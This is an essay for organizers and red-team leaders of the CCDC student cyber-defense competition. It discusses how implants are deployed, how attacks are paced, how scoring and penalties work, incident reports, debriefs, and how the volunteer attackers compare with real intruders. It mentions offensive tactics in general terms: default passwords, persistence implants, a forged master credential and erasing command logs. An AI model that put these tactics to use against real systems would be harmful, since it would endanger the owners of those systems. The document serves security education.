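A red team needs one place to see these reports. In another post for Cobalt Strike, Mudge pointed out that a full account of each compromised machine is hard to produce because a CCDC red team doesn't work through a single system. The shared page at the 2018 final addressed much of this problem. Student red teams at RIT use a similar board, *PWNboard*, which poptar7 adapted for competitions.

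Silence from an implant is harder to interpret. The installation may have failed, the students may have removed the implant or blocked its connection, or the machine may be switched off. Suppose ten teams each defend Larkfield's four servers and two workstations, so 60 implants should report back, and after ten minutes 54 have. If the missing six all belong to one team, that team's network is probably down and somebody should try again when it returns. If six different teams are each missing their directory server, the implant probably doesn't work reliably on that machine, and those teams have started with an advantage. The red team has to record results by team and machine to tell these cases apart, because the total is the same in both.

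The 2018 organizers added a check that didn't depend on the attackers' tools. Attackers had to leave a marker on each machine they controlled, and software on the students' machines confirmed it was there. The check protects students from exaggerated claims and gives the attackers proof when students dispute a claim.

Drops also fail for ordinary reasons. At the 2014 final, the red team lost five to ten minutes when hotel staff plugged a small refrigerator into its electrical circuit and cut the power. The program Mudge used to install his Windows implants kept crashing that year, and he had to write a replacement. He had also seen scripts fail completely at other events, leaving each attacker to grab whatever access they could. When that happens, the defending teams no longer share a starting condition, and the red team leader should record this because the final scores won't show it.

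After the red team installs its implants, its access soon starts to vary from team to team. By the second morning of the 2013 final, it still had access to Windows machines on every team's cloud network but had lost its foothold on some teams' local networks. The students were required to set up each Windows machine to reach the internet through an intermediary server. Implants that communicated over the internet couldn't connect from machines where this hadn't been done, so a team could block some implants simply by not completing the setup.

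Other differences come from the attackers. Each cell adds its own tools, and some cells notice more than others. Luck also matters when students restore a machine to its original state, because the attackers then have to break in again. In 2015 Mudge told students that the red team was usually too busy to break back in quickly. A team that restored its machines while its attackers were at lunch could gain more time than another team.

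The 2026 final shows why the malware's first reports matter. One team escaped the common malware, and Qweary credits the students with removing it beforehand. But the joke in the attackers' chat was that this was the only team where the backdoor "didnt work" on either network. The students earned the result if they removed working malware, but were partly lucky if it never ran properly. Qweary's explanation is more detailed and more likely to be right, but a record of the malware reporting from that team's network on the first morning would settle the matter.

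Organizers can avoid the race by letting the red team install its implants before the students arrive. Mudge wrote in later advice for Cobalt Strike that some events do this, and in 2015 he favored moving CCDC in that direction. The red team can then test every implant and fix any that fail before scoring starts, but students lose the chance to keep the attackers out by acting quickly. Installing the implants first is probably the better choice for an event about finding an established intruder, or one whose results have to support a close comparison.

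### Who benefits from secrecy?

A common drop is a fair test only if no team has studied it beforehand. By 2026, custom malware new to the students had come to be expected at the final, according to Levinson in The Star. New malware is also more likely to get past antivirus software, which mostly catches programs it already knows. Mudge told finalists in 2015 not to expect much from antivirus software. He also deliberately left automatic persistence out of Cobalt Strike because, if he included it, "everyone will know to look for it."

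Regional attackers may rely more on familiar tools. NECCDL tells its students that Microsoft's built-in antivirus will stop many implants by itself if they check that it is running. A team that wins its regional by relying on that antivirus may be unprepared for the final.

Attackers have a reason to keep quiet during the event. At the Mid-Atlantic regional, volunteers playing law enforcement can "arrest" a red team member whom students have identified, according to Ghetto Forensics (2018). The attacker loses their computers and sits out for 20 minutes, and the students can gain 500 points. Students identified some attackers who had posted about their attacks online, because they recognized their own systems in the posts.

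Once the event is over, students gain most from publication. iDigitalFlame (2020) released the attack tools from Pros Versus Joes, a similar contest, as *pvj-ctf-redtools* so that blue teams could understand what had happened to them. Publication can also make the next event fairer. Borges warned in 2018 that finalists who hadn't looked at Cowen's yearly debriefings were at a disadvantage against teams that had. Universities that reach the final often have notes and former competitors to consult, so newcomers have more to gain from a public account.

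Publishing tools lets other red teams reuse them and gives their developers recognition, but it also means someone has to write new ones. After explaining the Michigan kit in detail, its creator said the next one would have to be better. Criminals can read the same pages as students, and working code is more useful to criminals than a description of how to find and remove an implant.

The 2018 red team published part of its work and held back the rest. Borges explained the engine behind the package in February, about two months before the final, so any student could learn how it combined implants. He and Levinson presented the engine at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, in August. Members had developed some of the implants just for CCDC. In 2026 the Western red team set up a private server for developing AI tools together, though Qweary had already released their own AI tools openly.

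The timing of a red team's disclosures matters because the season has several rounds. After the 2013 Western regional, and before the national final, Mudge described his methods but withheld his full kit. If he had released it then, the finalists with the most time to study it would have gained an advantage that had little to do with defending a network. A red team leader can avoid this by waiting until after the national final, then giving every school the same description of what each implant changed, how it communicated and how a defender could have found it.

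## Pacing the attack so that students learn

Once the red team has access, it has to decide how quickly to use it. Attackers who control every network within minutes could wreck them all on the first morning, but then the students would spend two days reinstalling machines and get little practice at finding an intruder. At the finals Mudge described in 2013 and 2015, the red team broke in at once, spent the first day quietly stealing data, and on the second day destroyed every machine it could reach.

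### The first few minutes

In his account for Cobalt Strike, Mudge says he needed one to two minutes in 2013 to scan the student networks for two commonly exposed services, then try default passwords and a well-known flaw on the machines that responded. That year, for the first time at a national final, the attackers had a list of likely passwords. By 2018 they had automated the scanning, the break-ins and the installation of implants. Borges reports in *Red Teaming at NCCDC 2018* that they had access to machines across all the teams in well under five minutes. In 2026 Qweary's cell took 15 minutes to control its blue team's *domain*, the group of machines and accounts that a directory server manages.

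Qweary timed control of a whole network, while Mudge and Borges timed footholds on individual machines, so the 2026 figure doesn't show that students' systems had become harder to break into. Fuller's slides giving students an attacker's perspective, *How to Win CCDC* (2026), still place the break-in and the planting of backdoors in the first five minutes.

The red team hurries because it may not get another chance to break in. Mudge saw CCDC as an exercise in detecting and responding to intrusions, and he thought that once students had patched their machines and set up a firewall, attackers who weren't already inside probably wouldn't get in. Real intruders often get past those defenses by tricking an employee, but the events he attended had no employee software for him to attack that way. A team that kept him out for the first ten minutes might have had no incident to investigate all weekend.

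Some students complain that this is unfair. Fuller answers that real attackers will have begun attacking their future employers before the students are hired, and that nobody at work will warn them of an attack. This is a good answer for an event about responding to intrusions, but it is less satisfying for students who have practiced securing machines quickly, since Mudge told the 2015 finalists that they could do nothing about the opening attack.

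For many teams, the red team's speed may not matter much. At the 2013 Western regional, where students had a two-hour head start, Mudge found that default passwords still worked on many machines. An organizer could probably give regional teams a head start without leaving the attackers idle, and would find out which teams used it.

### A quiet first day

In 2013 Mudge had strict orders to do nothing on the first day that might reveal the red team. He recorded keystrokes, copied interesting files, took screenshots and occasionally looked for machines that the opening attack had missed. In his 2015 advice for Cobalt Strike, he told finalists that the red team wanted them to think it was the worst red team they had ever met. Students who feel safe complete their injects, save snapshots and build a network they trust, which gives them something to lose by the second day.

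A quiet first day also shows which teams look for an intruder without being prompted. But a team that never looks gets no practice until the second morning, when the damage appears a day after the break-in. If attackers instead deface a website at 10:00 on Friday, even an inattentive team starts investigating by 10:15 and has most of two days to improve. It will probably complete fewer injects, though, and may spend the day on the most visible problems.

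A red team leader can combine the two approaches. The attackers might stay silent until Friday lunch, then run one noisy program that a careful student could trace back to a quiet implant. The students would have the evening to think about what they had found before the destruction began.

Other accounts describe similar patience, though not always an order to stay hidden. *Conquering Goliath as a CCDC Blue Teamer*, by a former competitor who now attacks mainly in the Midwest, tells students that intruders will explore the network, plant ways back in and then wait for the right time to strike. Qweary's 2026 account mentions no general order to stay hidden, but Qweary did save one means of access for later, a forged credential that worked as a kind of master key. The students' activity on the first day kept forcing Qweary to make a new one, so Qweary set the last one aside and used other ways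 in. The students never completed the reset that would have canceled it, and it still worked on the second day.

Red teams also pace their attacks over the season. According to *Conquering Goliath*, attackers at qualifiers test their tools and perhaps run some light attacks, and they usually save their biggest tricks for regionals and the final. This makes sense for learning, because a new team that has left its default passwords in place doesn't need an elaborate attack to learn what it did wrong.

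### The snapshot dilemma

On the second morning of the 2013 final, Cowen told the red team to destroy every machine it controlled. When the students restored a machine from a snapshot, the implant inside the snapshot would contact the red team, and the attackers would destroy the machine again. Mudge told the 2015 finalists to expect about four hours of this.

The red team gets in within minutes, so students must restore either infected snapshots or the original copy from before the competition, which has none of their work. Mudge called this a catch-22.

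Suppose the attackers wipe Larkfield Supply's directory server at 9:00 on Saturday. The students can restore Friday evening's snapshot in 15 minutes, but the attackers will notice and wipe the server again 20 minutes later. Restoring the original copy also takes 15 minutes, and the students change its default passwords quickly enough to keep the attackers out. They then need 90 minutes to repeat Friday's work before the other machines can use the server properly.

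| Choice | Working time by 10:45 | Working time by 1:00 | State at 1:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep restoring Friday's snapshot | 60 minutes | 135 minutes | Still infected |
| Return to the original copy | None | 135 minutes | Clean |

Both choices give the students the same working time over the four hours, but for most of the morning the clean copy looks like a mistake. This may be why students in 2013 waited so long to return to clean copies, though many teams had done so by the end of the morning.

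The red team broke back into restored cloud systems easily, but it lost so much access to the teams' local networks that it welcomed any new way in. The order to destroy everything scared Mudge, who liked to keep access until the end. A leader who gives that order at 9:00 risks leaving the attackers with much less access by the afternoon.

Mudge gave the 2015 finalists two options. He would have risked returning to the original copy, as long as the team didn't lose points it had already earned. The other option was to work out how the implants communicated and block that communication, which lets students keep Friday's work. Students can also prepare for a return to the original copy. If Larkfield's team had written down each change on Friday and could repeat them all in 30 minutes, the clean server would have run for 195 of the 240 minutes.

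By 2018, the backups contained implants too, so students had to hunt for the attackers, take their tools apart and work out how they first got in. Borges thought the event was valuable because it gave students this experience of an active breach. The work is closer to investigation than restoring the same machine seven times, but it is also much harder, and a team that can't do it yet can no longer rely on restoring from backups, the simplest way to recover.

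### A delayed attack on everyone

The malware that turned almost the whole scoreboard red in 2026 was quiet at first, then suddenly destructive. According to Qweary, the team that escaped was the first to find it, and others eventually removed it too.

The attackers waited before activating the malware, which gave the students a fair chance to find it. Malware that acts as soon as it arrives mostly tests whether the attackers got in. A delay of several hours rewards students who search machines that seem to be working normally.

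Activating it everywhere at once also gave each team the same problem with the same time left to solve it. In his guide for red teams, written for Cobalt Strike, Mudge recommended that cells occasionally cause a catastrophe at the same time, such as posting customers' credit card details on the company's website. The 2013 red team did this to every blue team it could.

However, an outage alone is a crude measure, because a team that was ten minutes from removing the malware and a team that never looked for it would both have had one. The red team could tell them apart by recording when each team first found the malware and finished removing it.

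A leader planning such an attack also has to choose how to trigger it. Mudge told finalists in 2015 that the red team didn't typically use timers, so students could probably protect a machine by cutting off its communication with the attackers. That defense would fail against malware on a timer, and students would have to find the malware itself. They should at least have a reasonable chance to find it before the timer runs out.

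### How much pressure helps?

Andy Green told Kennesaw State University that attackers will always compromise the student teams, and that the event is for training, not "burning boxes." In 2013, however, Cowen's order was to burn boxes. Evan Anderson, who founded the national red team with Cowen, wrote in Security Intelligence that the competition lets students feel the chaos and stress of a compromise while they still have to serve customers and report to managers.

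Whether a destructive attack teaches students anything depends largely on when it happens. Students who lose a server at 9:00 on Saturday have hours to recover it, and recovery is a large part of the work they are training for. At the end of the 2026 final, Qweary permanently deleted 1,000 clients from a billing database and permanently disabled a name server. This may have taught the students to keep separate backups, but they would have had time to use one if the attack had come that morning.

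Many students seem able to handle a harsh attack. One competitor wrote around 2011 about feeling overwhelmed from the start and losing control of the firewall. Morale was low by the end of the first day, but the team recovered and had some fun once its countermeasures started working. A former University of Central Florida student recalled a first national final where a much stronger red team and unfamiliar systems lowered the team's morale. The team practiced harder and won in 2014. Another student forgot to change a web administrator's password at a Midwest qualifier, suffered for five hours, and later advised other teams to keep track of every login.

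These stories are encouraging, but they come from people who stayed interested enough to write about the competition. Students who gave up on security after a bad weekend are less likely to have published anything.

Teams differ in how much pressure they can handle. By Saturday noon, the best Larkfield team may have removed every implant while the worst is still trying to get its web shop back online. At the 2013 Western regional, the two leading teams had unusual restrictions on outgoing connections. Mudge's account for Cobalt Strike describes how he tested by trial and error what traffic could get out, and eventually found a route that colleagues could use against those teams. This put more pressure on the strongest defenders without adding to the pressure on the other teams.

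Three years later, the Western red team took every team down when it got the chance, partly to even out the scores for keeping services running. The Nexus Decode post about that event objects to students saying that the red team always wins. It argues that the red team isn't competing and is more like a natural disaster from which students have to recover. The comparison is a useful reminder to attackers who have become too competitive. But unlike a natural disaster, a red team can ease off, as the Mid-Atlantic attackers did in 2006 when the organizers told them to take a break.

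The red team's leader can't tell from the scoreboard when to ease off, because failed services show up red whether students are close to a solution or have given up. Better signs that a team is stuck are that it restores the same snapshot for the third time, sends no new incident reports, or leaves its keyboards. Attackers working in another city can't see students leave their keyboards, so they need the judges in the students' rooms to tell them. The leader can then leave one important machine alone for half an hour, or ask the organizers to have someone pose as a customer and make a complaint that contains a clue.

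Attackers' tempers also affect the pressure on students. When Egyp7 took down the name service of the blue team that had locked the attackers out in 2026, a colleague joked that the students deserved it for their firewall. Yet strict control of outgoing and incoming connections is at the top of Fuller's list of things that stop the red team. The attack was defensible as an exercise, since a determined intruder might well respond to good defenses with sabotage. But the students should still be told that their firewall was working, or they may think it was a mistake to build it.

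Keeping a service down all day is harder to justify. Qweary filled one server's disk and kept it full, which probably disabled a service for most of the second day. The disk filled faster because the students were recording all network traffic. It is useful for students to learn that this can happen, but those who don't find the cause in the first hour or two may learn nothing more from another five hours without the service.

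Mudge thought a red team leader should start by deciding what the students ought to experience. The US military academies did this in 2006, when they set learning objectives first and then designed their annual contest around them, according to *Cyber Defense Exercise*. If a CCDC leader writes down that every team should investigate one intrusion and recover one destroyed server, the attackers have a reason to slow down once a team has had enough of either.

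### When a prank teaches something

Red teams enjoy pranks. At the 2013 Western regional, one attacker gave two blue teams full-screen control of each other's desktops, and game servers appeared on students' machines. At the 2026 final, attackers enlarged one team's mouse pointer by about 2,000%. The students kept working, so the attackers added hundreds more pointers and crashed the machine.

A harmless prank can alert students to a compromise. NECCDL tells its students, "If you see bananas on your screen, then the machine is compromised." A team that has missed every quiet implant may finally start looking when its mouse pointer fills the screen. Pranks therefore work well at the end of a silent first day but poorly at the start.

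Some pranks also demonstrate a specific mistake. In 2026 attackers clicked the button that displays a hidden password while a student was typing, and nobody on the blue team noticed. Another cell posed as orange team members and persuaded students to give them a username and password. Both can be excellent lessons if somebody explains them afterwards.

Other pranks mostly waste the students' time. Swapping two teams' screens stops both from working, and may show each team something private about the other's defenses. Mudge also changed settings on student machines so that the machines couldn't reach the website for injects. Students could learn to diagnose this, but they might also lose points for business tasks they could otherwise have completed.

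Pranks can also make students suspicious of ordinary faults. *Conquering Goliath* mentions teams that reported a hack because their keyboard shortcuts had changed or the F key wasn't working. The red team had caused neither problem, and the reports wasted everyone's time.

A prank has some value if the students can find its cause, undo it and keep working in the meantime. It becomes humiliating when attackers single out one student, repeat it after the team has understood, or invite others to laugh at people who are already overwhelmed. Fuller puts getting frustrated first in a list of students' mistakes and tells students to ignore the red team's posturing. That is sound advice, but the attackers are experienced professionals and shouldn't rely on much younger students to keep things friendly. Most of these stories come from attackers who found the pranks funny, so the leader could ask the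 students whether they found them funny too.

### What studies have measured

No study seems to have compared teams given a quiet first day with teams given a loud one, or to have tested what students could do before and after each. *CTF for education* (2026) describes practice against live volunteer attackers as valuable experience, which is plausible but doesn't help a leader choose between schedules.

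Researchers studying CCDC have mostly looked at why some teams do better than others. In *Cyber Teaming and Role Specialization in a Cyber Security Defense Competition*, Buchler, La Fleur and colleagues (2018) studied eight teams of eight students over two days at a Mid-Atlantic regional. Observers rated each team's collaboration and leadership, and participants answered a survey about their skills and experience. Experience, effective collaboration and specialized roles all predicted higher scores. The red team followed a playbook of goals spread over the event, such as stealing data, defacing websites and changing records. The researchers didn't compare this schedule with another, and a high score may only reflect what a team knew before it arrived.

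*Situational Awareness as a Measure of Performance in Cyber Security Collaborative Work* describes a small trial at the Pacific Rim regional, based on the idea that defenders who understand their situation perform better. *Neurophysiological and emotional influences on team communication and metacognitive cyber situational awareness*, a study of 36 Norwegian military cadets during a five-day exercise, pays more attention to stress. Studies like these could help explain how pressure affects a team, but a red team leader can't use them to schedule attacks.

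The most relevant numbers come from the Czech exercise in *Timely Feedback in Unstructured Cybersecurity Exercises*. The 20 professionals who took part had three hours to explore their networks on the first day and six hours of attacks and other tasks on the second. Afterwards, they rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (completely agree).

| Team | Final place | Found it difficult | Found it useful | Found it well organized |
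|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 3 | 5th | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Team 4 | 4th | 4.25 | 4.50 | 4.00 |
| Team 5 | 2nd | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.30 |
| Team 2 | 3rd | 3.33 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Team 1 | 1st | 3.00 | 3.50 | 3.25 |

Team 3, which finished last, found the exercise hardest and also rated it most useful. These ratings don't show that red teams should push harder. The researchers could match only 16 answers to a team, so each average rests on about three people. Teams that liked the organization also rated the exercise more useful, and Team 3 may have been generous in its ratings generally. All five teams faced the same planned attacks, so the differences reflect the participants more than the pressure. The ratings do suggest that people can lose badly and still value the experience, at least when asked the same afternoon.

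A league could test pacing at a practice event, where treating teams differently wouldn't affect who reaches the final. At the Western invitational, which has 45 teams, the organizers could randomly choose about half to face visible attacks from the start, and use a script to keep the attackers silent on the other networks until the afternoon. A week later, every student would get a fresh network with an intruder already inside and an hour to find out how the intruder got in.

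## Scoring the attack and explaining it afterwards

An attack can lower a blue team's score in two ways. If it stops a service, the team earns no points from the automatic checks until the service works again, whoever caused the outage. If it gives the attackers access or data without stopping a service, the team loses points only when a red team member reports the break-in and the organizers accept the report.

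### From break-in to penalty

The attacker has to tell the organizers which machine the red team entered, how it got in, what level of access it gained and what it took. The organizers then look up the penalty. The 2012 Mid-Atlantic regional used a list that included these:

| What the attackers obtained | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Administrator access to a machine | 100 |
| Ordinary user access to a machine | 25 |
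| User names and passwords | 50 |
| A sensitive file | 25 |
| Customers' names, addresses and card numbers | 200 |

Penalties for access and theft added up. The students would have lost 150 points if attackers had gained administrator access to Larkfield Supply's directory server and copied its passwords. Each method counted only once against the same machine, so using the same route again half an hour later added no penalty, but using a different route did.

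This rule stops attackers from collecting points repeatedly for one mistake and gives them a reason to try other routes. But a team that leaves a hole open all weekend loses no more for the break-in than a team that closes it in ten minutes. The slower team usually loses points in other ways, because attackers who keep their access can keep stopping services. At the 2012 national final, a team lost 50 points when a service failed six checks in a row, and another 50 for every six further failures.

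### Proof of access

Organizers need a way to check what attackers claim. Tenable's *The Mid-Atlantic Regional CCDC 2010 Event* reports that attackers updated the scoring system by running a program on the machines they had compromised. *Red Teaming at NCCDC 2018* reports that the software that checked the markers the black team introduced at that year's national final verified the attackers' persistence as well as their access.

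A marker shows whether the red team controlled a machine but not how it got in, so judges still need the written report to decide whether a route is new. The marker can also outlast the access it is supposed to prove. At the 2026 final, Qweary left a scheduled task on one machine that kept two marker files in place until the last second, with no attacker connected. The files proved only that the students hadn't found the task, not that anyone could still have logged in.

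Iowa State University runs defense contests on a simulated internet called ISEAGE, and uses files called flags as proof of a break-in. Attackers either steal a flag, which stands for the company's data, or plant one. Under ISEAGE's *Competition Rules*, attackers submit stolen flags to the scoring system, which verifies them, and the students may challenge a capture. A missing flag counts as stolen unless the students can show that it is there. Without this rule, a team could protect its flags by deleting them.

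### A worked score

At the 2026 Northeast regional, NECCDL gave half the available points for services and half for injects. Successful attacks then reduced a team's total by at most half the available points. Teams could win back points lost to particular attacks by submitting accurate, well-supported incident reports.

Suppose 10,000 points are available and Larkfield's students earn 6,500 of them, 3,700 from services and 2,800 from injects. They lose 2,400 because of the red team's reports and recover 900 through their own incident reports, so they finish with 5,000.

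If 800 of those 2,400 points were for stealing the customer database, and the attacker who stole it never wrote up the theft, the students would finish with 5,800 even though the data was still stolen. The last row of the table adds a rival team that earned as many points, prevented the theft and suffered the other attacks, but wrote no incident reports.

| Case | Earned | Lost to the red team | Recovered | Final score |
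|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database stolen, attacker reports it | 6,500 | 2,400 | 900 | 5,000 |
| Database stolen, attacker doesn't report it | 6,500 | 1,600 | 900 | 5,800 |
| Database protected, no incident reports | 6,500 | 1,600 | 0 | 4,900 |

The team that protected its customers finishes last in this table. It deserves to lose some points for not reporting what happened, since a company needs to know. But nothing the students did explains the 800-point gap between the first two rows.

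The cap doesn't affect these scores, because the red team would have to take 5,000 points to reach it. The cap is half of the points a team could have earned, however many it did earn, so a team with only 5,000 points could in principle lose them all.

Teams also lose points for repairs. The Northeast black team deducted 30 points times the next number in the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8) for each penalized request to restore a server. A team that asked for six restorations would lose 600 points from its services score. An attacker who kept wiping a server could therefore lower a team's score considerably without filing a report.

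### Incident reports

NCCDC requires an incident report to cover what happened, what it affected and how the team will fix it. The account of what happened should include network addresses, a timeline, any cracked passwords, the access the intruder gained and the damage. A thorough report that correctly identifies an attack may reduce the penalty for it, but a vague or incomplete one earns no partial credit.

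To earn points, Larkfield's students would need to explain in their report that someone logged in with the factory password at 9:15, installed an implant and created an extra administrator account on the directory server at 9:30. They would attach the log entries, tell the owner that the intruder could have read customers' orders, and list what they removed and which passwords they changed. It would not be enough to write that a hacker got into the web shop and that they had blocked the address. NECCDL advises students to write the executive summary in terms "your grandparents would understand."

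Students also have to decide whether they are looking at an attack. The Northeast organizers ask teams to consider whether they caused the problem themselves, and a very poor report can increase the red team's deduction. At the 2025 Mid-Atlantic qualifier, National CyberWatch Center let judges give negative scores for frivolous or excessive reports. These penalties keep judges from having to read too many guesses, but they also teach students to wait until they are sure. In a real company, waiting two hours to report a reasonable suspicion while collecting screenshots would be a mistake.

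A report can also fail through no fault of the students if the attacker never wrote up the break-in. There is then no penalty to reduce, and a judge who checks the red team's records won't find the attack. Similarly, the Northeast regional randomly checked whether employees could log in. A team that failed a check could recover the five points by reporting the cause, but only if the red team confirmed the activity.

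At Iowa State, students lose 100 points for each flag the attackers take or plant. ISEAGE's *Competition Scoring Guide* lets them earn back up to 50 by explaining exactly how it happened and how they will prevent a repeat. The red team grades the explanation. Its members know what happened, so they are well qualified to judge accuracy, but they are also grading people they have just spent the day attacking.

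### What a final rank measures

A CCDC rank combines how well a team keeps services running, completes business tasks, resists attacks and writes about them, and it also depends on how thoroughly the attackers reported. Qweary's opponents at the 2026 final had under 1,000 points for services and lost over 2,500 to accepted red team reports. Their sixth place doesn't show that they removed the shared malware in time but never found the hidden access Qweary's cell had on eight Linux machines.

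The timing of the attack also matters. Magill recalls in *CCDC* that the University of Central Florida wasn't among the leaders in any category on the second morning of the 2024 final. The red team then more aggressively exploited the access to other teams that it had gained the day before, and Central Florida won. When an outage forced a reset halfway through the second day in 2025, the organizers assured teams that the competition was essentially decided. Magill, who later captained the team, was understandably uneasy about that.

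A high rank may even mean that a team had little chance to show it could handle an intruder. In *Dispelling Myths of Red/Blue Cyber Competition Through Metrics*, Phan (2020) describes what attackers from Sandia National Laboratories recorded at the 2019 CyberForce Competition. Of the 22 weaknesses the organizers had planted, about four worked against the average team, and a fifth of the teams left no way in. Phan concluded that the winners had found the planted weaknesses and closed every route in, but that the event hadn't tested whether they could read logs, notice a compromise or respond to one. The winners also thought the event was poor for learning.

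CCDC finalists rarely have that problem, since the red team gets into every network within minutes. For them, the useful question is how long the attackers stayed. Security staff call the time between an intruder's first access and its discovery *dwell time*. Suppose attackers enter two copies of Larkfield's directory server at 9:05 by the same route:

| Record | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Students discover the intruder | 9:50 | 3:00 |
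| Students remove the intruder | 10:05 | 3:30 |
| Attackers return by the same route | 1:00 to 1:20 | Never |
| Time to detection | 45 minutes | 5 hours 55 minutes |
| Time from detection to removal | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Total time with access | 1 hour 20 minutes | 6 hours 25 minutes |
| Penalty for access under the 2012 list | 100 points | 100 points |

Team A responded much better, although it failed to close the original hole. The penalty is the same for both.

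Organizers could collect most of these times without much extra work. Attackers can note when they enter, students can put the time of discovery in their incident reports, and the software that checks for markers can run every few minutes. The Sandia attackers kept such notes by hand. One entry gives the approximate time when students removed an account the attackers had added. But another, about a defaced website, ends with "when did they fix defacement?" Everyone's clocks also have to agree. NECCDL warned its teams that the clock on the site where they submitted injects might differ from their own.

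Another approach is to start after the break-in. Phan recommended that CyberForce stop deducting points for initial access and test how students respond instead. In *I didn't win a national cyber competition, here's why*, an00brektn describes how CyberForce was doing this with half of its network by 2023. A scorekeeper who already had access announced that an attack had taken place, and the students had to work out what had happened. This measures investigation much more directly than a CCDC rank does, though it can't show whether the students would have noticed the attack unprompted.

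### What a good debrief contains

At the national final, red team leader Cowen gives a yearly debriefing on the red team's usual methods, its custom tools and how to respond to incidents. An individual red team cell can tell one student team what happened on that team's network, in order, including what the students never noticed.

The 2026 Northeast schedule allowed 45 minutes on Sunday for the red, black and white teams' debriefs combined, so a red team cell with much to explain should also write it down. After the 2026 final, Qweary's AI tool produced a 703-line account for the blue team and the organizers. It mapped the network, paired every technique with a fix, analyzed the stolen passwords and assessed the defense. The account is a valuable reference, but tired students would probably get more from a one-page summary placed before it. The summary could give the first way in, when the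 students could have caught it, the defense that hindered the attackers most and one skill to practice.

Advice also has to fit the rules. Magill found the national red team's feedback after 2024 helpful and relevant, but it tended to recommend steps that students had already considered and rejected because they feared organizers would penalize those steps as against the spirit of the competition. A red team leader can avoid this by going over the main recommendations with the chief judge beforehand. Magill also complains that students' passwords have repeatedly appeared on debriefing slides, which makes students reluctant to change passwords on compromised machines. The presenter can easily blank out the passwords on the slides.

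Iowa State's February 2026 contest wasn't part of CCDC, but its debrief shows how ordinary the routes in can be. ISEAGE's *Red Team Debrief* (2026) lists default passwords first among the most common ways in, followed by a 2020 flaw that lets an attacker take over an unpatched directory server. Attackers also exploited badly configured certificates, which computers use to prove identity. A registration page gave new users administrator rights over the whole network. About a quarter of the teams had kept the default secret key in a web application, so anyone who knew the key could pose as the application's administrator. The attackers wrote a script to find these teams. They also used a fake login page to get into some teams' management systems.

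Students could have prevented most of this by changing default values, installing an old update and checking what a new account was allowed to do. The figure for the secret key is especially useful because a team can see from it that many others made the same mistake. The slides are less precise about time. Attackers were on one machine "for a long time unnoticed", but its defenders would learn more from the number of hours.

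Several slides describe problems with students' attempts to earn points back. Others list faults that kept attackers from logging in to some servers remotely, such as closed connections and servers that couldn't reach the directory server. Phan saw a similar difficulty at CyberForce, where the red team couldn't tell a service that students had switched off from one they had protected with a firewall. A red team should ask the students which they had done before praising or criticizing them.

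### How scoring goes wrong

Uneven reporting is probably the hardest problem to detect from the final scores. Writing reports takes time away from attacking, so a red teamer who reports diligently can take more points from a blue team than a better attacker who dislikes paperwork. AI tools that draft reports may widen this gap. The platform the national red team used in 2018 could standardize reporting across several regions. At midday, a leader can also compare each cell's reports with the markers on its blue team's machines and ask about any machine that has a marker but no report.

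Judges have to read incident reports at the end of a long day. The 2025 Mid-Atlantic qualifier set aside half an hour between the end of scoring and the announcement of results. If ten teams each had six reports to be read in that time, a single judge would have 30 seconds per report. At that pace, judges are likely to favor reports that look professional over accurate ones. An earlier deadline for most reports would help, as would a second reader for any decision that could change who advances. Students have little recourse afterwards because NCCDC treats results as final from the closing ceremony.

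Attackers can also start chasing points. The 2018 platform kept a running total for each red team member across competitions and years. This is good for recognition, but it rewards members for attacking the easiest teams. CyberForce had this problem before 2018, when its attackers concentrated on teams they could already hack, which Phan called "beating a dead horse." The Sandia group changed its aim from beating the students to evaluating them, and prepared scripted attacks for all the scored weaknesses to test the students fairly.

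The first thing Egyp7 taught Qweary was to erase the record of typed commands on every machine. Real intruders do this too, so it is a fair test of whether students copy their logs to another machine. But it may leave the attackers with the only full account of the break-in, and if they took poor notes, nobody can check the penalty or explain the attack. Iowa State requires its red team to keep detailed accounts of every attack and releases them after the competition. A CCDC leader could ask for the same, and have attackers write down the time, machine and route before they erase anything.

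## How closely the volunteers resemble real intruders

Erasing records is one of the volunteers' more realistic habits. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), some intruders in 2025 cleared logs and disguised changes to files so thoroughly that investigators could hardly reconstruct what was stolen. Other habits, such as enlarging a victim's mouse pointer until the machine crashes, probably occur only in contests.

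Mandiant, part of Google Cloud, bases its figures on more than 500,000 hours of investigating break-ins in 2025. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draws on almost a hundred contributors and covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. Neither company can count intruders nobody has found, so both probably understate how long the best intruders stay.

| Feature | CCDC volunteers | Real intruders |
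|---|---|---|
| Way in | Inherited passwords and known flaws | Software flaws 31%, phishing 16%, misused credentials 13% |
| Knowledge beforehand | The team packet, identical networks, sometimes a password list | Whatever they find, buy or get from another group |
| Time before discovery | Two days at most | Median of 14 days, or 122 for spies |
| Aim | Points and teaching | Mostly money, sometimes intelligence |
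| Stealth | Often quiet on the first day, loud on the second | Criminals hide until they want payment, spies for as long as they can |
| Destruction | Wipe machines that students can restore | Destroy backups so that victims have to pay |
| Cost of being caught | A lost foothold | Lost income or intelligence, possibly arrest |
| Targets at once | About ten copies of one network | Many different organizations |

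### Getting in

CCDC attackers usually start with inherited passwords and well-known flaws. In Verizon's data, attackers began 31% of breaches by exploiting a software flaw and 13% by misusing credentials, such as stolen passwords. Software flaws were the most common starting point for the first time in the 19-year history of Verizon's report (TechTarget, *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, 2026). At most 44% of real breaches therefore start in one of the volunteers' two usual ways, and using a factory password printed in the team packet is an unusually easy form of credential misuse.

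Real flaws can also be harder to close. *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's summary of its own findings, estimates that attackers exploited a flaw an average of seven days before its patch came out (Kutscher, 2026). Students can prevent a break-in through an old flaw if they patch it quickly enough, but a company can't install a patch that doesn't exist yet. Still, the neglected networks that students inherit are plausible. Verizon found that organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as under active attack, and that a full fix took a median of 43 days.

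Phishing, which means tricking people into giving up passwords or opening malicious links, is a bigger gap. It started 16% of the breaches in Verizon's data. Mandiant counts 6% for email and 11% for phone calls, about the same in total. The CCDC events Mudge attended had no employee software to attack this way. Volunteers sometimes trick the students themselves, as the cell did in 2026 by posing as orange team members. But students know they are in a contest, so they are warier than a busy payroll clerk would be. An organizer could have orange team volunteers play employees who occasionally click on a malicious link, so that students have to work out whose account the attacker has taken.

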